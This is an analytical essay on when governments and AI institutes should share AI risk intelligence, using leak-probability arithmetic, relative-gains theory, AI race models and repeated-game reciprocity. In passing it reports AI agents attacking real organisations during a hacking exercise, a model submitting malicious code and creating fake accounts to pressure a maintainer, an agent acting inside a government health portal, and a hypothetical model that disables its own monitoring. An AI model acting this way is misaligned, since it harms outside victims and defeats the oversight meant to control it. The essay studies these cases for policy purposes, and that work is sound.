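The best-known cyber incident report doesn't quite test the placement of such reports. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems. Its *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that AISI had run one hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent took action against real people and organisations on the live internet. A follow-up in October described the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and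 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026).

Thurnherr's category instead covers attacks on AI companies, where a detailed report could show a thief how to steal a model. Reports on how an agent behaved and reports on how a company's defences failed are both called incident reports, but they carry very different risks. Companies do share reports on failed defences with each other. Through the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* arrangement, AI developers tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

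### Removing detail

An institute can share a finding without sending the full report. For example, if it discovers that a model can break into a widely used hospital records system, it could send any of three versions of its report.

| Version | What a recipient can do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI models can now break into some hospital systems" | Put hospitals on alert | Decide that hospitals are worth trying |
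| The product's name and the kind of weakness | Take the product offline or watch it closely | Search for the weakness in the right place |
| The full log, with the prompts used | Repeat the attack and check that a repair works | Copy the attack |

Each step down the table makes the report more useful to both sides. Canada's institute suggests writing separate versions for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need everything. When the institute cannot release a question set, it would describe how it built and checked the set and perhaps add invented examples. A partner could then judge whether the test was sound but could not run it.

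A dispute over Microsoft's software shows the drawbacks of removing detail from shared information. Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, Microsoft gives security companies technical details of flaws in its products before it releases the fixes, sometimes with proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that an attack works. The programme has about 100 partners, who learn of flaws up to five days before the public, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025). In 2025 Microsoft alerted them to a flaw in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Hackers were exploiting the flaw by 7 July, and they eventually broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons.

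Microsoft blamed the SharePoint attack on hackers backed by the Chinese state, and about a dozen of the partners in its alert programme were Chinese. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, the researcher who disclosed the dates of the alerts thought somebody in the programme had most likely used them to build the attack. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, says Microsoft's response appears to confirm that Beijing passes the alerts to its hackers. But nobody has published proof of a leak, and Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) says it is unclear how the attackers found the flaw.

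In August 2025 Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to the Chinese companies. They now get what Windows Central quotes as "a more general written description" when the patch is released. A leak of that description would do little damage. But the programme was meant to help the companies protect their customers in the days before a patch, and they can no longer do that.

### How the number of recipients matters

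A calculation with invented numbers shows how the size of a group affects the decision. Suppose again that each recipient leaks with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, and that a leak causes the sender a loss of 100. With *n* recipients, the expected loss is 100 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ). The table compares a fixed benefit of 10, however many governments receive the intelligence, with a benefit of 3 for each recipient.

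| Recipients | Expected loss | Net result, fixed benefit of 10 | Net result, benefit of 3 per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | +8.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 7.8 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| 5 | 9.6 | +0.4 | +5.4 |
| 6 | 11.4 | −1.4 | +6.6 |
| 10 | 18.3 | −8.3 | +11.7 |
| 192 | 97.9 | −87.9 | +478.1 |

The benefit of sharing is fixed when a government wants a second opinion on a test. One capable partner can supply it, and telling nine more adds only risk, so the expected loss outweighs the benefit beyond five recipients. When a government warns others about a flaw in common software, the benefit grows with each recipient, because every country that repairs its systems closes off a route of attack. Sharing is then worthwhile with any number of recipients. The first recipient adds 2 to the expected loss, and each later one adds less because the secret may already be out. The tenth adds 1.7 and the 192nd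 adds 0.04.

The size of the group therefore doesn't alone determine whether a government should share, and a larger group is sometimes better. If the benefit per recipient is only 1, the sender loses by telling 80 or fewer governments and gains by telling 81 or more. If a warning is likely to get out anyway, a sender may do better to tell everyone than to tell a few dozen.

The amount of detail also changes the result. Suppose the benefit of the full report is again fixed at 10, and a shorter report would halve the benefit to 5 but cut the harm from a leak from 100 to 20. The full report is the better choice for up to three recipients. The shorter one is better for four or more, and is still worth sending to 14. A government can also send both, giving the full report to its closest partners.

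The assumption that recipients leak independently is doubtful, as Microsoft's Chinese partners illustrate. FDD notes that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services and to report vulnerabilities they discover to the industry ministry. If a leak is a loss of 100 and each of twelve companies has a 2% chance of leaking, the expected loss is 21.5 if they leak independently, but 2 if being under the same law means they either all leak or all keep the secret. However, such a law probably raises the chance of a leak well above 2%. At 30%, the expected loss is 30 whether the sender tells one company or all twelve, so dropping eleven of them would not reduce it. Microsoft applied its restriction to countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, which makes more sense than shortening the list.

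Recipients also differ in how careful they are. Suppose nine of ten recipients each have a 0.5% chance of leaking and the tenth has a 15.5% chance, for an average of 2%. The expected loss is 19.2, and leaving out the careless recipient cuts it to 4.4. No other change to the group would help nearly as much, but the sender can make this one only if it knows which recipient is careless.

A government that shares information may never find out who leaked it. Microsoft suspended a Chinese partner in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement, but it declined to name anyone in the SharePoint case. In a group of a hundred, a recipient that leaks has a good chance of never being identified, so it has less reason to be careful. The 2% chance that a recipient leaks would then rise as the group grew, and the expected losses in the table would be too low for the larger groups.

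## How relative power changes the calculation

In the calculations so far, a partner's gain was either counted as a benefit to the sender or left out. When the partner is a competitor, a sender concerned about relative gains may count that gain as a loss.

### Grieco's formula and two replies

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this concern as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the value a state places on an exchange, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it cares about the gap between them. If k is zero, the state looks only at its own gain. CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations* explains that Grieco used this idea to amend the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

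Suppose a leader and a follower in AI consider exchanging reports on accidents with AI agents. The leader gains only 2 because it has already seen most such accidents, while the follower gains 8. If k is the weight each side gives to the difference between their gains, the exchange is worth 2 − 6k to the leader, which is positive only if k is below one third. At k = 0.5 it is worth −1, so the leader refuses even though the reports would make it safer. The exchange is worth 8 + 6k to the follower, so the follower wants it more as k rises.

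The two sides can sometimes make such a deal acceptable by changing its terms. If the leader sends shorter reports that are worth only 4 to the follower, the exchange is worth 2 − 2k to the leader, so the leader accepts if k is below 1. If the follower instead gives the leader something worth 3, each side gains 5 and the gap disappears. Concern about relative gains can therefore reduce how much the two sides exchange without preventing the exchange altogether.

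Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains do impede cooperation between two states, but matter much less among more than two, and that the concern weakens as the number of competing states grows. A simple extension of Grieco's formula, not Snidal's own model, shows why. Suppose the leader compares its gain with the average gain of all other states, and states outside the exchange gain nothing. With one outsider, the leader falls 6 behind the follower and moves 2 ahead of the outsider. The average gap is 2, so the leader benefits from sharing at any k below 1. With three outsiders, the average gap is zero.

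This works only if the outsiders don't receive the warning. If the leader publishes it and every other state gains 8, the average gap is 6 again, and sharing is worthwhile only if the leader's sensitivity to gaps is below one third, however many states there are. The research project that CORDIS describes raises a related objection, that Snidal's result fails for public goods among many states. The extension also assumes that the leader cares equally about every other state. If two states are far ahead of the rest in AI, each will care mostly about the other, and Grieco's two-state formula is the better guide.

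Snidal adds that relative gains matter much less if the exchange was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. A warning about a flaw in software that both countries use is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the sender benefits from the repair whatever the other side does. A swap of secret test results is closer to one, because each side would like to receive the other's results while withholding its own.

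Robert Powell's 1991 reply explains where k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, comes from. He argues that states care about a gap because a rival could turn it into a military advantage. If war would damage both sides so much that neither would use force, a state can take its own gain and ignore its partner's. If force is a real option, the same exchange may collapse.

For AI, this suggests that k depends on the subject of the intelligence as well as the partner. Even two nuclear powers that would never fight have reason to guard a better hacking method, because a rival can use it immediately without starting a war. A rival can do little harm with a report on chatbots that give patients bad advice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of countries racing towards superintelligence, includes a similar variable called "winner's advantage". It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that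 the winner takes everything, and partly reflects how quickly a lead in AI becomes a military lead.

Nobody can observe k directly, so the formula is easy to abuse. An official who refuses to share out of habit or embarrassment can always claim that the rival would have gained more.

### Information in race models

A government worries most about a rival's gains if it thinks the two are in a race. Researchers have used several formal models to study how the risk of a shared disaster changes when the racers know more about one another.

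The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The enmity *e* is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting safety does.

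If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning when a rival otherwise would is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the teams choose that level, or full safety if μ/(*en*) exceeds 1.

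When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks. Such a team is unlikely to win, because every other team would have to be even weaker. When all teams know all capabilities, the leader's safety level *s* depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1 (full safety), so a narrow lead is dangerous even when both teams are very capable.

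The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When two rivals tell each other how capable they are, they move from the fourth column to the fifth. In these examples, that raises the danger in two cases, lowers it in one and makes no difference in one. The danger is always lowest when neither side knows even its own capability, but a state that tests its own AI systems already knows how capable they are. The model also leaves out the purpose of testing, which is to find hazards and repair them.

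*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two states, a parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much luck matters. If one state is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting safety, it wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 99% at *m* = 50. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, states are more tempted to cut corners on safety, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

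In this model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut back on safety when they learn they are close. The second effect is larger only when the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

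Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of these effects. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the space race, because it showed Washington, which had not been hurrying, that the race was close. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

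The four cases are weak evidence for the model because they were chosen to fit it. A government also can't measure *m*, so it is unclear how decisive the AI race is. The paper suggests that officials probably believe decisiveness is high when they expect fast progress and feel sure how to achieve it. By that standard, many officials in 2026 would believe it is high, the condition under which revealing capabilities is most dangerous.

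In the paper's basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's tests are also risky, and the danger rises with the loser's share of the risk. Each state then bears the whole burden of its own caution, but part of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins. The extension seems closer to AI, where companies have caused accidents while testing unreleased models.

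### Sharing safety knowledge

Risk reports also contain knowledge about how to make a technology safer, which affects a race differently. In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a technology over time, with three possible levels of knowledge. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the most powerful version carries the greatest risk of disaster, except at the third level, where the technology is completely safe. Each state can always see the other's level, so the model cannot show the effects of secrecy.

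The paper's most surprising result is that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower may hold back, and above 20% the leader may too. Suppose the leader shares a safety finding that lowers the risk from 21% to 16%. Each attempt is now safer, but both states start making attempts they had avoided, and the overall chance of disaster goes up.

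Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter rivals, who may already be using their most dangerous technology, so any safety improvement helps. In this model, a modest safety finding is therefore more likely to backfire between cautious competitors than between enemies. The paper suggests that researchers sometimes wait until a finding reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safe enough to replace the dangerous one.

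In the model, a follower holds back if it is so far behind that cutting corners would not help. A follower is most dangerous when it is behind but capable and strongly averse to losing. It then gambles by cutting corners, and the leader may rush to finish first. Such a race becomes safer if the follower catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from an experiment.

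In each of these models, some kinds of information are not dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI companies that would each prefer to stop if, and only if, their rivals stop. When they can't monitor one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that another will give up first. States may face a similar problem. If so, a report confirming that a rival has paused a dangerous project could reduce the danger, while a report on how capable its AI models are could increase it.

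### When rivals shared nuclear safety technology

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines when the United States has helped rivals by sharing technology that makes nuclear weapons safer and more secure. An important example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until the operator enters a code. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about these locks, hoping it would build its own. In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories worked directly with Russian ones to protect warheads and nuclear material. But the United States declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001, though it paid for other security measures in Pakistan.

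Hostility alone does not explain this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union were more hostile in the early 1960s than the United States and China were for most of the 1990s, yet the Soviet Union got the help. Ding attributes the difference to the complexity of the technology. Rivals can share a simple safety device as an idea, which the recipient's engineers then develop themselves. A complex device requires know-how that engineers pass on by working together, which can reveal how the sender's weapons are designed. The recipient also has to worry that a foreign device contains a hidden switch that would disable its weapons. Ding therefore argues that sharing complex technology depends on trust between the two countries' experts.

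In the race models, a state learns its rival's capability immediately and without effort, and a safety improvement works for anyone who has it. But Ding's cases suggest that the form of the information matters as much as the relationship between the states. A warning to check whether AI agents can escape their test environment, like the idea of the lock, can fit in one sentence. Sharing a monitoring system built into a model's training may require engineers to look at each other's code.

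Ding's evidence also has limits. The United States was the sender in every case and was usually ahead, so the cases show little about when a country that is behind will share. And a method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, whereas a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful. An American official in 2026 could accept all of Ding's history and still think sharing AI safety methods with a rival is riskier than sharing bomb locks.

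The United States may have cooperated more readily with China on nuclear matters because its lead was so large. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when exchanges began after the political opening of the early 1970s, the United States was far ahead in every nuclear field and China was a latecomer eager to learn. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. This history fits the idea that a leader shares more easily with a rival it does not expect to catch up, but relations worsened for many other reasons over the same decade.

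### The leader

Suppose an institute in the leading country finds that a new model, which can work alone for a week, learns to switch off the software that monitors it. The institute knows which part of the training causes this and how to prevent it.

A full report would reveal to a close follower that such a model exists, give a hint about how the developers trained it, and provide a fix for its flaw. The follower might speed up after learning how far ahead the leader is, as Washington did after Sputnik. It could copy the training method while avoiding the flaw. It could also use the fix to deploy models that it had held back as unreliable, perhaps in its armed forces. The leader's fear of helping a rival is therefore reasonable even if the report covers only safety.

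Staying silent about a flaw can hurt the leader too. If the follower's model switches off its monitoring and attacks systems abroad, the leader may be among the victims. Secrecy helps the leader only until the follower finds the flaw by itself, so it probably won't provide a lasting lead. If finding the flaw would take three months, sharing it saves the follower three months of work and spares the leader up to three months of exposure to the follower's accidents.

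The leader might also get something in return for sharing its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Money does not work as well, because once the leader is far enough ahead it has no reason to keep paying, and the follower knows this. Shared knowledge would let the follower rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When early advances in AI bring small benefits, the leader can make such a deal even with a follower that is far behind. When they bring larger benefits and being first matters a great deal, the follower has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain.

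The leader learns less from others than they learn from it, but it still learns something. A follower may have built its models by a different method, or released them to people who use them in unexpected ways, and so have seen accidents that the leader has not.

### The close follower

The follower has to judge whether a warning from the leader is true. The leader benefits if its rival slows down, whether or not the danger is real. The follower cannot inspect the leader's unreleased model, and it may notice that the leader has kept developing after sending the warning. A government already subject to export controls on chips has further reason to suspect that the warning is also meant to slow it down. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles are a precedent for misleading a rival in the hope that it will back down.

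Grieco's formula doesn't account well for this fear. It predicts that a follower that gains 8 while the leader gains 2 will be eager to accept, whatever its k. But the follower is unsure of V, its own gain. If a false warning leads it to pause a useful project for six months, its gain might be −3 and the leader's +3, so the exchange is worth −3 − 6k. It should then refuse to act on the warning even if it doesn't care about relative power.

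The more readily the leader would send a false warning, the less the follower can learn from a warning. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and that the leader always warns when it is. If the leader never sends false warnings, the follower can be certain of the danger once it receives a warning. If the leader would send a false warning half the time when there is no danger, the follower should raise its estimate to 46%. If the leader would send a warning whether or not there is danger, the estimate should stay at 30%.

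Reproducing the finding would reassure the follower, but it would need the details the leader is most afraid to give away. The leader can partly solve this by sending a test that the follower can run on its own models, without sharing the training method or the repair. If the follower's models also switch off their monitoring, the follower has its own evidence. If they don't, the follower remains in doubt, because the warning may still be true of more capable models. The leader would be more convincing if it paused its own work on such models, since it too would give up some progress because of the warning.

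A follower that reports its own accidents also reveals how advanced its AI is. If it is closer than the leader thought, the leader may cut back on safety to stay ahead. If it is further behind, the leader may relax, but the follower has weakened its position in any later negotiation. The leader most needs to hear about accidents when the follower is neglecting safety to catch up, which is also when the follower has the most reason to hide them.

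### States without advanced models

A state that has no advanced models isn't competing with the leader, so the leader loses little relative power by warning it. The state still gains more than the leader in Grieco's formula, but k, the leader's sensitivity to that gap, should be close to zero because the state could hardly use its gain against the leader. If the leader refuses to share the warning, it more likely fears a leak to a real competitor or harm to its own AI industry.

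A state behind the leader in AI usually learns from shared intelligence how to protect itself, for example which systems to take offline or which products to avoid. It may also have evidence that the leader lacks. For example, Australia held records of what an American agent, built by OpenAI, had done inside its Medicare portal. Sending such records abroad reveals which of a state's systems are weak and how long it took to notice the activity, so embarrassment can be a stronger reason for silence than competition.

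A state that depends on foreign AI developers may doubt a leading state's warnings. A warning that a certain class of model is too dangerous to release widely may be true, but it may also keep that model from foreign companies while the leading state's own companies use it. The dependent state cannot easily test the claim or do without the foreign developers' products.

States outside the race could also affect it. Stafford and colleagues consider whether such states should help a dangerous follower catch up, or help the leader pull so far ahead that the follower gives up. Either course looks useful in some circumstances in their model, but they advise against treating this as a general recommendation. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the danger in their model. A third state trying to adjust the gap would need to know how far apart the rivals are and how willing the follower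 is to gamble, and it would probably know less about both than the rivals do.

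## Reciprocity when cheating is hard to see

A government that can tolerate its partner's gains usually still wants something in return for its intelligence. The political scientist Robert Keohane introduced the distinction between specific and diffuse reciprocity in the journal International Organization (1986). Specific reciprocity is an equal exchange, while diffuse reciprocity is looser. In his account, the partners in diffuse reciprocity may be a whole group, whose members contribute partly because they feel obliged to.

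Intelligence services call a direct swap quid pro quo and a looser exchange do ut des ("I give so that you may give"). Tuinier, Zaalberg and Rietjens write in *The Social Ties that Bind* (2022) that many, perhaps most, arrangements between services work by do ut des, because contributions differ in value or arrive at different times.

Two AI institutes could easily swap test results on an agreed day, and each would notice if the other sent nothing. Incident reports are harder to swap because incidents don't happen on a schedule. If one country has six serious incidents in a year and another has one, insisting on equal numbers would leave five warnings unsent. A government also can't judge what a report is worth until it has read it, and by then it has the information. Diffuse reciprocity, which doesn't require each exchange to balance, avoids these problems, but a partner can go years without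 contributing before anyone is sure of it. Keohane concluded that neither form of reciprocity is a perfect formula for cooperation. An AI agreement could combine them by requiring regular swaps of test results and, separately, a warning whenever a serious incident occurs.

### Paying in another currency

A state with little intelligence of its own can offer something else in exchange. Walsh describes how Britain's current and former colonies supplied some of the listening posts and airfields that American agencies needed close to the Soviet Union in the early cold war. Tuinier and colleagues recount that after 2001 the CIA traded information from its technical collection for local expertise on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan, which it would have found expensive to build up.

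In return for intelligence on AI risk, a country with spare electricity could host data centers. If criminals in a country use AI for fraud in a language that few American testers speak, its government could explain how the fraud works. A small state could also support the sender's proposals on AI standards.

The political and economic favours that recipients give in return are much easier to verify than intelligence. The sender can count the servers or watch the vote, but the recipient can't easily tell whether the intelligence is complete. Walsh warns that recipients may give up valuable political and economic benefits for poor intelligence. A recipient that hosts a data centre in return has some protection, because it can threaten to restrict the site later. It has less protection if it offers a single vote, which it can't take back.

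### What it takes for sharing to last

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation worthwhile, because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*).

Suppose two governments decide in every round whether to share intelligence. A government gets T if it cheats while its partner shares, R if both share and P if both stay silent, where T > R > P. Each government multiplies the value of next round's benefits by δ, which lies between 0 and 1, so at δ = 0.9 a benefit of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today. If a government cheats, its partner finds out with probability *q* and never shares again. If the partner doesn't find out, they carry on as before.

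The condition for sharing to last follows in five steps.

1. Cheating once brings an immediate gain of T − R.
2. If the partner finds out, the cheater gets P instead of R in every later round, so it loses R − P each time.
3. Losing 1 in every later round is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), today. The expected loss from cheating is therefore q(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).
4. Sharing lasts if this loss is at least as large as the gain: q(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.
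5. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms with δ gives δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + q(R − P)).

A government that wouldn't gain by cheating once wouldn't gain by doing so repeatedly either, because each time it gets away with cheating, it faces the same choice again.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the thresholds are:

| Chance of detection, *q* | Minimum weight on the future | Rounds the arrangement must be expected to last |
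|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 21 |

The last column assumes that governments discount the future only because something unrelated might end the arrangement. Twenty-one rounds take 21 years if governments exchange intelligence annually, which is a very long time in AI, but less than two years if they exchange it monthly. Frequent exchange therefore makes poor detection easier to tolerate.

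Governments can also make cheating less tempting. Walsh notes that partners can limit sharing to topics where their interests closely align. If this cuts T from 5 to 3.2, the threshold at q = 0.05 falls from 0.95 to 0.67. Partners can also offer other benefits, such as funding or a private line to senior officials, and threaten to withdraw them. If T stays at 5 but a caught cheater would lose 10 per round instead of 2, the threshold at q = 0.05 falls from 0.95 to 0.80. But this threat works only if the partner would really give up a valuable relationship over one withheld report.

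Some exchanges offer no gain from cheating. Cynthia Nolan compares one intelligence-sharing exercise to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for smaller game alone. Each prefers to cooperate if the other does, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If T is 2, R is 3, P is 1 and a government that shares alone gets 0, a government does better by sharing if it thinks its partner is more than 50% likely to share too. The partners mainly need reassurance that the other will share. Two institutes that want to build a common test, which neither could finish alone, are probably in this position.

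### Why partners rarely notice

Walsh gives several reasons why *q* is low for intelligence. Governments ask for intelligence because they are uncertain, so they can't easily spot a false answer. Finished intelligence also contains judgements, which a sender can slant more easily than the raw information behind them. Agencies rarely reveal their sources in full, even to other agencies of their own government, so a partner can't expect to see them.

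Withholding is even harder to notice, because the recipient has nothing to examine. If Washington sends London no incident reports for three months, American companies may have had no incidents, they may have had some and not told Washington, or Washington may be withholding the reports. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, so even if the American government had been honest, London could have inferred little from its silence.

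A government that discovers cheating may still be unable to punish it. If London learned from an intercepted message that a partner had hidden a dangerous test result, complaining could reveal that London was reading the partner's messages. Walsh adds that governments keep most sharing arrangements secret from outsiders, so a victim can't easily damage a cheater's reputation without revealing what they had agreed to share. The *q* in the formula is therefore the chance that the victim notices the cheating and is willing to act on it. If the victim notices 40% of the time and acts in half of those cases, *q* is only 0.2.

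Dividing up the work makes this problem worse. If one institute tests AI models for hacking ability and another tests them for biological risks, both save effort, but neither has its own results to compare with the other's. Walsh points out that specialization raises both the gains from sharing and the damage from defection. Specialization probably also lowers *q*, so a little duplicate testing may be worthwhile as a check on partners.

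Nobody has measured *q* for intelligence agreements. *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, a University of Maryland thesis, notes that until recently research on the subject was mostly descriptive and scholars tended to treat each case as unique. The numbers above show how the threshold moves, but they can't be used to predict whether any actual agreement will last.

### What a partner can check

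A government that receives intelligence on AI risk can sometimes check it by repeating the test that produced it, which it can't do with most secret intelligence, such as a spy's report of a conversation.

| Intelligence | How the recipient can check it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test result for an open-weight model | Run the same test on its own copy | Other tests the sender ran |
| Test result for an unreleased closed model | Wait for the release and test the public version | How the model behaved without safeguards |
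| Test software | Run it | Better versions the sender kept |
| A flaw in widely used software | Look for the flaw in its own systems | Other flaws the sender knows about |
| An incident inside a developer | Ask the developer, which may refuse | Whether the incident happened at all |
| A forecast | Wait and see | The evidence behind it |

Two honest institutes can get different scores on the same test by chance. A recipient that repeats a test and gets a different score should therefore ask for the settings and logs before accusing anyone of cheating.

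Incidents are easier to check when they have victims outside the company. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Australia had records of its Medicare portal to compare with OpenAI's account. But if an agent disables its monitoring inside a company's network and harms nobody else, the company may hold all the evidence. Such an incident could be an important warning, and a foreign government would have almost no way of knowing if someone withheld it.

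*National Responses to Transnational Terrorism* (Jensen, 2012) models two countries that face the same terrorist threat and gather their own intelligence before deciding how much to spend on defence. They often overspend by more than they would if both knew everything. But if each can share its intelligence in a way the other can verify, there is an equilibrium in which both share fully and neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. Verification can thus support sharing without the long future of repeated dealings that cooperation requires in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although governments may never reach this equilibrium.

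Governments can check the reports they receive for false claims, but this doesn't show whether a partner has withheld other reports. They could make withholding easier to notice by exchanging lists of the tests they have completed, without the results. A partner that saw a test of a model's hacking ability on the list could ask why it had received no result. The list would reveal little about how to misuse a model, though a developer might object if it disclosed an unreleased product. A government could still hide a bad result by leaving the test off the list, but it would then have to conceal that the test took place, including from any developer staff who deal with both governments.

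### Free riding in larger groups

Free riding means taking a group's benefits without contributing. Tuinier and colleagues explain that it is more tempting in larger groups, where it is harder to work out where information came from and who is contributing. Services that worry about others free riding may send only second-class information, which leaves everyone worse off than if they had all shared fully.

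*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies this problem among companies that share reports of cyberattacks. In its simplest example, a firm gains G from each other firm that discloses and loses L if it discloses itself, perhaps because customers lose confidence. In a single round, each firm does better by withholding, whatever the others do. But with N firms, all of them do better if everyone discloses than if no one does, provided G is greater than L/(N − 1).

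With G at 4 and L at 2, the temptation to cheat and the loss from being caught are both 2 in a group of two, as in the example with two governments. In a group of five, each member gets 14 if everyone shares, 16 if it alone withholds and 0 if the others exclude it, so the temptation is still 2 but the loss is 14. This larger loss lowers the minimum weight on the future from 0.83 to 0.42 at q = 0.2.

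This result is fragile. If the reports overlap so much that a member gains only 8 from the other four together, the threshold rises to 0.63. If the group's size cuts the chance of detecting cheating from 20% to 3%, the five-member group loses its advantage. The group must also be willing to exclude a member it catches cheating. An alliance that needs a member's territory or votes may keep sharing with it, and under the formula that member then has no reason to contribute.

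Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain disclosure if a rating system gives them an imperfect public signal of who is reporting honestly. Without a rating system, a channel where firms tell one another whom they suspect can serve the same purpose. Pooling suspicions could help governments too. If each of four partners independently has a 5% chance of noticing a cheat, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them will. With the payoffs of the two-government example, that would lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.84.

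Governments would have more trouble than companies with either remedy. Someone rating their contributions would need to see secret reports, and a government that voiced a suspicion to four partners might expose how it got its evidence. If it withheld the evidence, the others would struggle to tell a real suspicion from a false accusation against a competitor. Tuinier and colleagues cite a milder remedy in NATO, where members discourage free riders through good-natured naming and shaming.

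*Sharing Secrets* (Fägersten, 2010) notes that multilateral intelligence cooperation existed and seemed to be growing, although earlier research had considered it unlikely because its gains were low and its risks high. Some members of such groups that look like free riders may do little harm. A small country that reports no AI incidents may have had none, and the countries that send it warnings still benefit if it acts on them.

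### Mistakes, unequal partners and new governments

In the basic model, a partner never mistakes honest behaviour for cheating, but real intelligence is often wrong for innocent reasons. Between 2000 and 2002, German services passed the United States fabricated claims from a single source about Iraqi biological weapons. Tuinier and colleagues use the case to show that even a reliable partner can unwittingly pass on false intelligence.

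False alarms raise the threshold substantially. Suppose that cheating ends the arrangement with probability 0.2 in that round, and that a false alarm ends it with probability 0.05 in a round when nobody cheats. The minimum weight on the future rises from 0.83 to 0.91, because governments can now lose the arrangement even if they are honest. Even if neither side cheated, the arrangement would end after 20 rounds on average. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.1, half the chance of catching a cheat, no weight below 1 is enough.

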